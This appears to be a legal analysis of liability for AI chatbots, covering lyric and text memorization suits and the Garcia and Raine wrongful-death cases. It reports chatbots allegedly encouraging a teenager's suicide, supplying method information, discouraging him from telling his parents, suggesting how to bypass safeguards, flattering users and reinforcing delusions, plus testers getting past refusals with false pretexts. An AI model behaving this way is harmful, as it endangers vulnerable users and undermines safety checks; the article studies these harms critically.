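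The study still matters to courts. Judges in two American cases in 2025 found that training could be fair use, but Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The experiments suggest that a well-prepared plaintiff might be able to show this, at least for a few famous titles.

### Munich, London and California

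The number of attempts matters much less when a plain request is enough. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics in Munich in November 2025. Ahmed and colleagues cite it as an example of copying with simple prompts. OpenAI could hardly argue that normal people would never type such prompts. The court found that both the lyrics in the model's answers and the lyrics memorized in the model could be infringing copies. The judgment was under appeal when the study appeared in January 2026.

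In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided the same month as the Munich case, the judge had to consider whether test prompts reflected real use. Getty had produced pictures bearing versions of its watermarks and claimed that they infringed its trade marks. It dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs during the trial. The trade mark claim succeeded in part for older versions of the image generator but failed for newer ones because there was no evidence that real users in Britain had received such pictures from them. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the separate question of whether the model itself was an infringing copy.

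The London approach is a useful middle course. It requires some reason to think that the output reached people who were not testing the product, but it does not require a plaintiff to prove a high failure rate.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case about song lyrics, the parties disputed how many of the chatbot's records would make an adequate sample. In May 2025 the court required five million, and Wang later treated that order as a guide. OpenAI objected that the California court had never weighed users' privacy against a demand for every record, because Anthropic had offered to produce in full any sample the parties agreed on.

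The right sample size depends on how rare the output is. The next table uses an assumed true rate of 1.2 copies per million conversations, the rate in OpenAI's sample. The last column shows the 95% interval if the sample contains the expected number of copies.

| Conversations | Expected copies | Range of plausible rates, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| 20 million | 24 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
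| 120 million | 144 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

Increasing the sample from 20 million to 120 million would add little for most purposes. A sample of one million would be a poor choice because it would have a 30% chance of containing no copies.

### What a defect case can borrow

Copyright law protects each work separately, so a single copy can infringe even if the model produces it only once in 5,179 attempts. The publishers want damages for each article, so it matters which articles a model has copied. A design-defect claim is about the product, and one answer recommending a dangerous dose does not make a chatbot's design defective. A court also needs to know how often the error occurs and what it would have cost to prevent.

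Copied text is also unusually good evidence of what a model has learned. Suppose, generously, that someone could guess each word of a 43-word passage correctly half the time. Their chance of guessing the whole passage at least once in 250 million attempts would be only about one in 35,000. A match that long therefore almost certainly comes from memorized text, even after that many attempts. But a model can easily produce a dangerous dose by chance, since it only has to get a number wrong. That is still a failure, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned a wrong fact.

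Frequency matters again in copyright law when courts consider fair use. OpenAI relies on the *Google Books* decision, in which an appeals court allowed Google to copy whole books for a search tool that displayed short extracts. The court held that a few lost sales were not enough to count against fair use and required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market for the original. This standard is closer to the risk-utility test, since a copy that appears once in a million conversations will replace fewer newspaper subscriptions than one that appears every time. But a lost subscription costs a publisher money, while a single answer recommending a dangerous dose can kill someone, so a rate that is harmless in a copyright case could be unacceptable for a medical question.

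The 88 million earlier conversations could be used to measure how well a safeguard works. If copying was common before OpenAI added its filter and rare afterwards, that would be good evidence that the filter worked. An injured patient could ask for the same comparison if a chatbot's maker had added a dose filter after her overdose. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but they can admit evidence of the repair to show that it was feasible, if the maker disputes that.

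A patient's lawyer could also ask for a random sample of real conversations, and would probably need far fewer than the Times did. Suppose one conversation in 100 includes a dose question and one dose answer in 10,000 is dangerous. A random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 200,000 dose questions and 20 dangerous answers. If the maker picked 200,000 conversations at random from only those with dose questions, the patient would still expect to find about 20 dangerous answers, and the other 19.8 million conversations could stay private. The maker would have to select conversations by what users asked, because selecting them by what the chatbot answered would leave out the harmless replies needed to calculate the rate.

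## Garcia and Raine: chatbots sued as defective products

Families who sue over a death often start with the conversation, which survives on a phone or in an account. Unlike the newspapers suing OpenAI, which had to search for copied text, they don't need a tester to show that the chatbot could produce such replies. The parties dispute whether the chatbot's design was defective, whether the user misused it, and whether it caused the death.

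### Is the app a product?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, includes the May 2025 order in which Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead.

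Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, so product liability law didn't apply. Conway acknowledged that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. Earlier judges had rejected product claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But when an injured plaintiff alleged that Lyft's app had distracted a Lyft driver, a Florida court had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea in it.

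Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to what the characters had said to her son about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and had no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Conway therefore treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it.

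The company's other main defence was the First Amendment right to free speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media without explaining what made them alike. Conway also cited Justice Barrett, who asked in a 2024 Supreme Court case whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a language model decides which posts to remove.

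In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the speech ruling plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He also thinks there is no real line between an app's defects and its ideas, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Finally, he argues that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages if the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring such checks. That argument is weaker now because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with large amounts of sexual material.

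Goldman is right that Conway's line between design and words is hard to draw for a chatbot. A dangerous dose reaches the patient as a few words on a screen, and a filter that blocks it has to judge those words. But an injured patient could keep the claim about the design by using the expert test suggested earlier, which compares a chatbot's replies with and without the filter. The patient would then be offering the replies as evidence about the design, without asking the court to treat the words themselves as the defective product.

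The ruling came from one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts. Lawyers have sometimes read it too broadly. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), for example, describes it as confirming that courts are extending a design-centred analysis to standalone AI systems.

No higher court will review it, either, and no jury decided whether the app was defective, because the case settled. A court filing on January 7, 2026 announced that Garcia had settled with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for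 good cause.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*.

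In the complaint, Adam's family blames features of GPT-4o, the model he used, including its memory of earlier conversations, its human-sounding show of empathy and its tendency to agree with the user. The family says these features were meant to keep people talking. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that their strict liability claim rests on the consumer-expectations test. This seems reasonable, because few parents know how a language model works, but most would expect it not to encourage a child to die, much as drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight. OpenAI could reply that months of conversation with a troubled teenager are closer to the complicated crash in *Soule*, and that a jury needs experts to judge them.

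The family also proposes safer designs, including age checks, parental controls, firm refusals to discuss methods of self-harm, and a feature that automatically ends conversations about self-harm. In its complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

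The comparison with copyright is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a reply, but weaker evidence that it could tell when to do so, because matching a known song lyric is much easier than recognising that someone is in danger. Ending the conversation could also hurt a person who has nobody else to talk to at that moment. A court might therefore find it easier to require a firm refusal to discuss methods, followed by an offer of help, than to require ending the conversation automatically.

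### OpenAI's answer

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had broken its rules, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

Under *Barker*, prohibiting a use protects a maker only if the use was not reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI let teenagers aged 13 and over use ChatGPT with permission, so it could easily have foreseen that some would use it without asking. OpenAI has a stronger argument that the user got around its safeguards, but the family alleges that ChatGPT suggested how to do it. If the transcript supports that, the workaround looks more like part of how the product behaved than an attack on it.

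Causation may be harder for the family to prove. OpenAI can point to other influences on Adam's life. The transcript can show how his messages changed over several months and which replies came before each change, but not what he would have done without ChatGPT. It is much better evidence than a failure rate, though experts could still disagree about it.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about foreseeability over a Florida shooting, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence is more persuasive when the harm falls on strangers and the user never reveals a plan, but Adam's parents say that he repeatedly discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

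### Where the cases stand

The Raine family has not yet had a trial. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the coordinated cases. The plaintiffs make similar claims about ChatGPT's design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

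In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs still have to obtain OpenAI's records and persuade the judge to admit their experts' testimony before a jury can hear the evidence.

A related federal suit against OpenAI can proceed, but the court has not ruled on ChatGPT's design. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while state courts handled the one by his mother's estate. Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't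 be halted* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot's replies show a design defect. New suits will give courts more chances to decide this. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week of October, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new suits against OpenAI.

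### A freak reply or a pattern?

A family with a transcript can still find it hard to use. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but that she had not, because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets. Even with full access, each side can choose the counts that help its case. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, while OpenAI emphasises that ChatGPT suggested getting help at least 100 times.

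Both counts could be accurate, but neither is a failure rate. The first counts messages about self-harm regardless of how well ChatGPT answered them, and the second counts only good replies. A court would need to know how many replies to messages about suicide were unsafe. It should also be wary of letting good replies offset unsafe ones, because even a hundred referrals to a helpline do not undo a later reply that encourages someone to die.

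Repeated sampling is useful here if an expert replays the actual conversation up to the harmful reply, as with the patient's dose question, and includes anything ChatGPT had stored in its memory. If 700 of 1,000 new replies are harmful, the original reply was typical of the model's behavior at that point. If only one is harmful, OpenAI could fairly call the original reply a rare exception.

But a rare harmful reply can become likely over a long conversation. Someone who received 3,000 replies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, would probably see at least one. One bad reply can also make the next more likely, because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. A tester who starts a new conversation for each attempt could therefore miss the problem entirely.

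On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. This helps the family more than a high failure rate in short tests would, because Adam used the product in long conversations. It also means that OpenAI should have tested such conversations, at least after it learned of the weakness.

### More than a million people a week

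OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so the first figure amounts to about 1.2 million people, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

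These figures estimate what users write, not how often ChatGPT answers badly. To study bad answers, OpenAI tested its August and October 2025 models on hard cases, with these results. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard, in more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% |
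| Replies with prohibited content, self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Replies with prohibited content, self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |

OpenAI's 9% error rate comes from test conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. A plaintiff's lawyer might still multiply 1.2 million people by 9% and tell a jury that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people in danger every week, but the calculation would be wrong. The true total depends on a figure that OpenAI did not publish.

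| Assumed share of those users who get an unsuitable reply | People a week |
|---|---|
| 9% | 108,000 |
| 1% | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 |

OpenAI reported that the rate of unsuitable replies in real conversations about self-harm and suicide had fallen by an estimated 65%. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. Plaintiffs should ask for the rates before and after the update, and for the method OpenAI used to find the conversations.

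OpenAI could challenge its own numbers on several grounds. A reply that falls short of its standard might only have left out a helpline, so it is not necessarily dangerous. Clinicians who rated replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so the line between suitable and unsuitable replies is unclear. OpenAI also cautions that because these conversations are rare, small changes in how it detects them can change the estimates a great deal.

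Suppose 300 of every million messages come from people thinking about suicide, and a detector finds 270 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag about 770 messages, about 500 of them false alarms. This matters for the Raines' proposal too, because a system that ended every flagged conversation would mostly cut off people who were not in danger.

The figures are strongest as evidence of foreseeability. After October 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect suicidal people to confide in ChatGPT. But Adam had died six months earlier, so his parents would need to show what the company had measured before his death.

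The improvement is also evidence that a safer design was possible. Clinicians found that the new GPT-5 model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. California courts, unlike federal courts, have allowed evidence of later safety improvements in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). OpenAI would answer that GPT-5 did not exist in April 2025. The family's best reply would be to show that some of the improvement came from training or filters that OpenAI could have applied to GPT-4o.

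OpenAI says its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for being difficult, but does not specify whether it scored each reply or each conversation. If 5% of conversations contain a bad reply, a user has a 5% chance of seeing one in a given conversation. That chance rises to 92% in a 50-reply conversation if the 5% rate applies to each reply and the errors are independent.

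### Sixty prompts, 1,200 replies

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, tested ChatGPT from outside OpenAI for its August 2025 report *Fake Friend*. Researchers opened accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers, collected 1,200 replies, an average of 20 per prompt, and classed 53% of them as harmful.

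This is good evidence that the harmful replies were not flukes. If the model had answered these prompts harmfully only 1% of the time, the researchers would have expected about 12 harmful replies, not more than 600. The group also reported the total number of replies, so readers can calculate a rate, which they could not do with the Times's Exhibit J.

The average, like OpenAI's single score for hidden instructions, doesn't show whether about half the prompts nearly always produced a harmful reply or every prompt produced one about half the time. Twenty replies per prompt are enough to tell these cases apart, so a court should ask for the 60 separate rates.

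The repeats also make the result look more precise than it is. With 1,200 independent replies, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If each prompt always produced the same kind of reply, the test would in effect have only 60 results, and the margin would be about 13 points.

OpenAI's lawyers would probably concentrate on the choice of prompts. The researchers wrote them to look for harm, so the 53% does not describe what teenagers usually ask or receive. When ChatGPT refused during the tests on the teenage accounts, the researchers sometimes gave an innocent-sounding reason and tried again. The developer interface may also lack safeguards that the app has, and it has no access to the age on an account. The group applied its own definition of harm, and some of the information may be easy to find in a library.

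Most of these objections are fair, but they limit the result without refuting it. A teenager can give a false reason as easily as a researcher can. For a family like the Raines, the test has a more serious weakness: it used short exchanges and was run after Adam's death. It could have overstated the risk to an ordinary teenager while understating the risk to someone who talked to ChatGPT every day for months. The family could cite the test as evidence that the safeguards were weak, but replaying Adam's own conversations would be much more convincing.

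### The AI LEAD Act

Garcia asked a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 to protect state product liability law. Two weeks later its senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, and its Republican chair, Josh Hawley, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety.

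Its definition of a design defect closely follows the newer Restatement, so the plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. That would require failure rates for both the alternative and the original. Outside experts would therefore need enough access to the model to build and test the alternative.

This test is harder for a Californian family to meet than *Barker*, under which the company must justify its design. But the bill would let states keep stronger protections, so it would help most in states where judges still doubt that software is a product. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had not become law by December 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

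Even if the bill passed, it would settle only the part of *Garcia* about whether a chatbot is a product. Congress cannot take away a constitutional right by statute, so a developer could still argue that its chatbot's replies are protected speech, and a court would have to answer the question that Conway left open.
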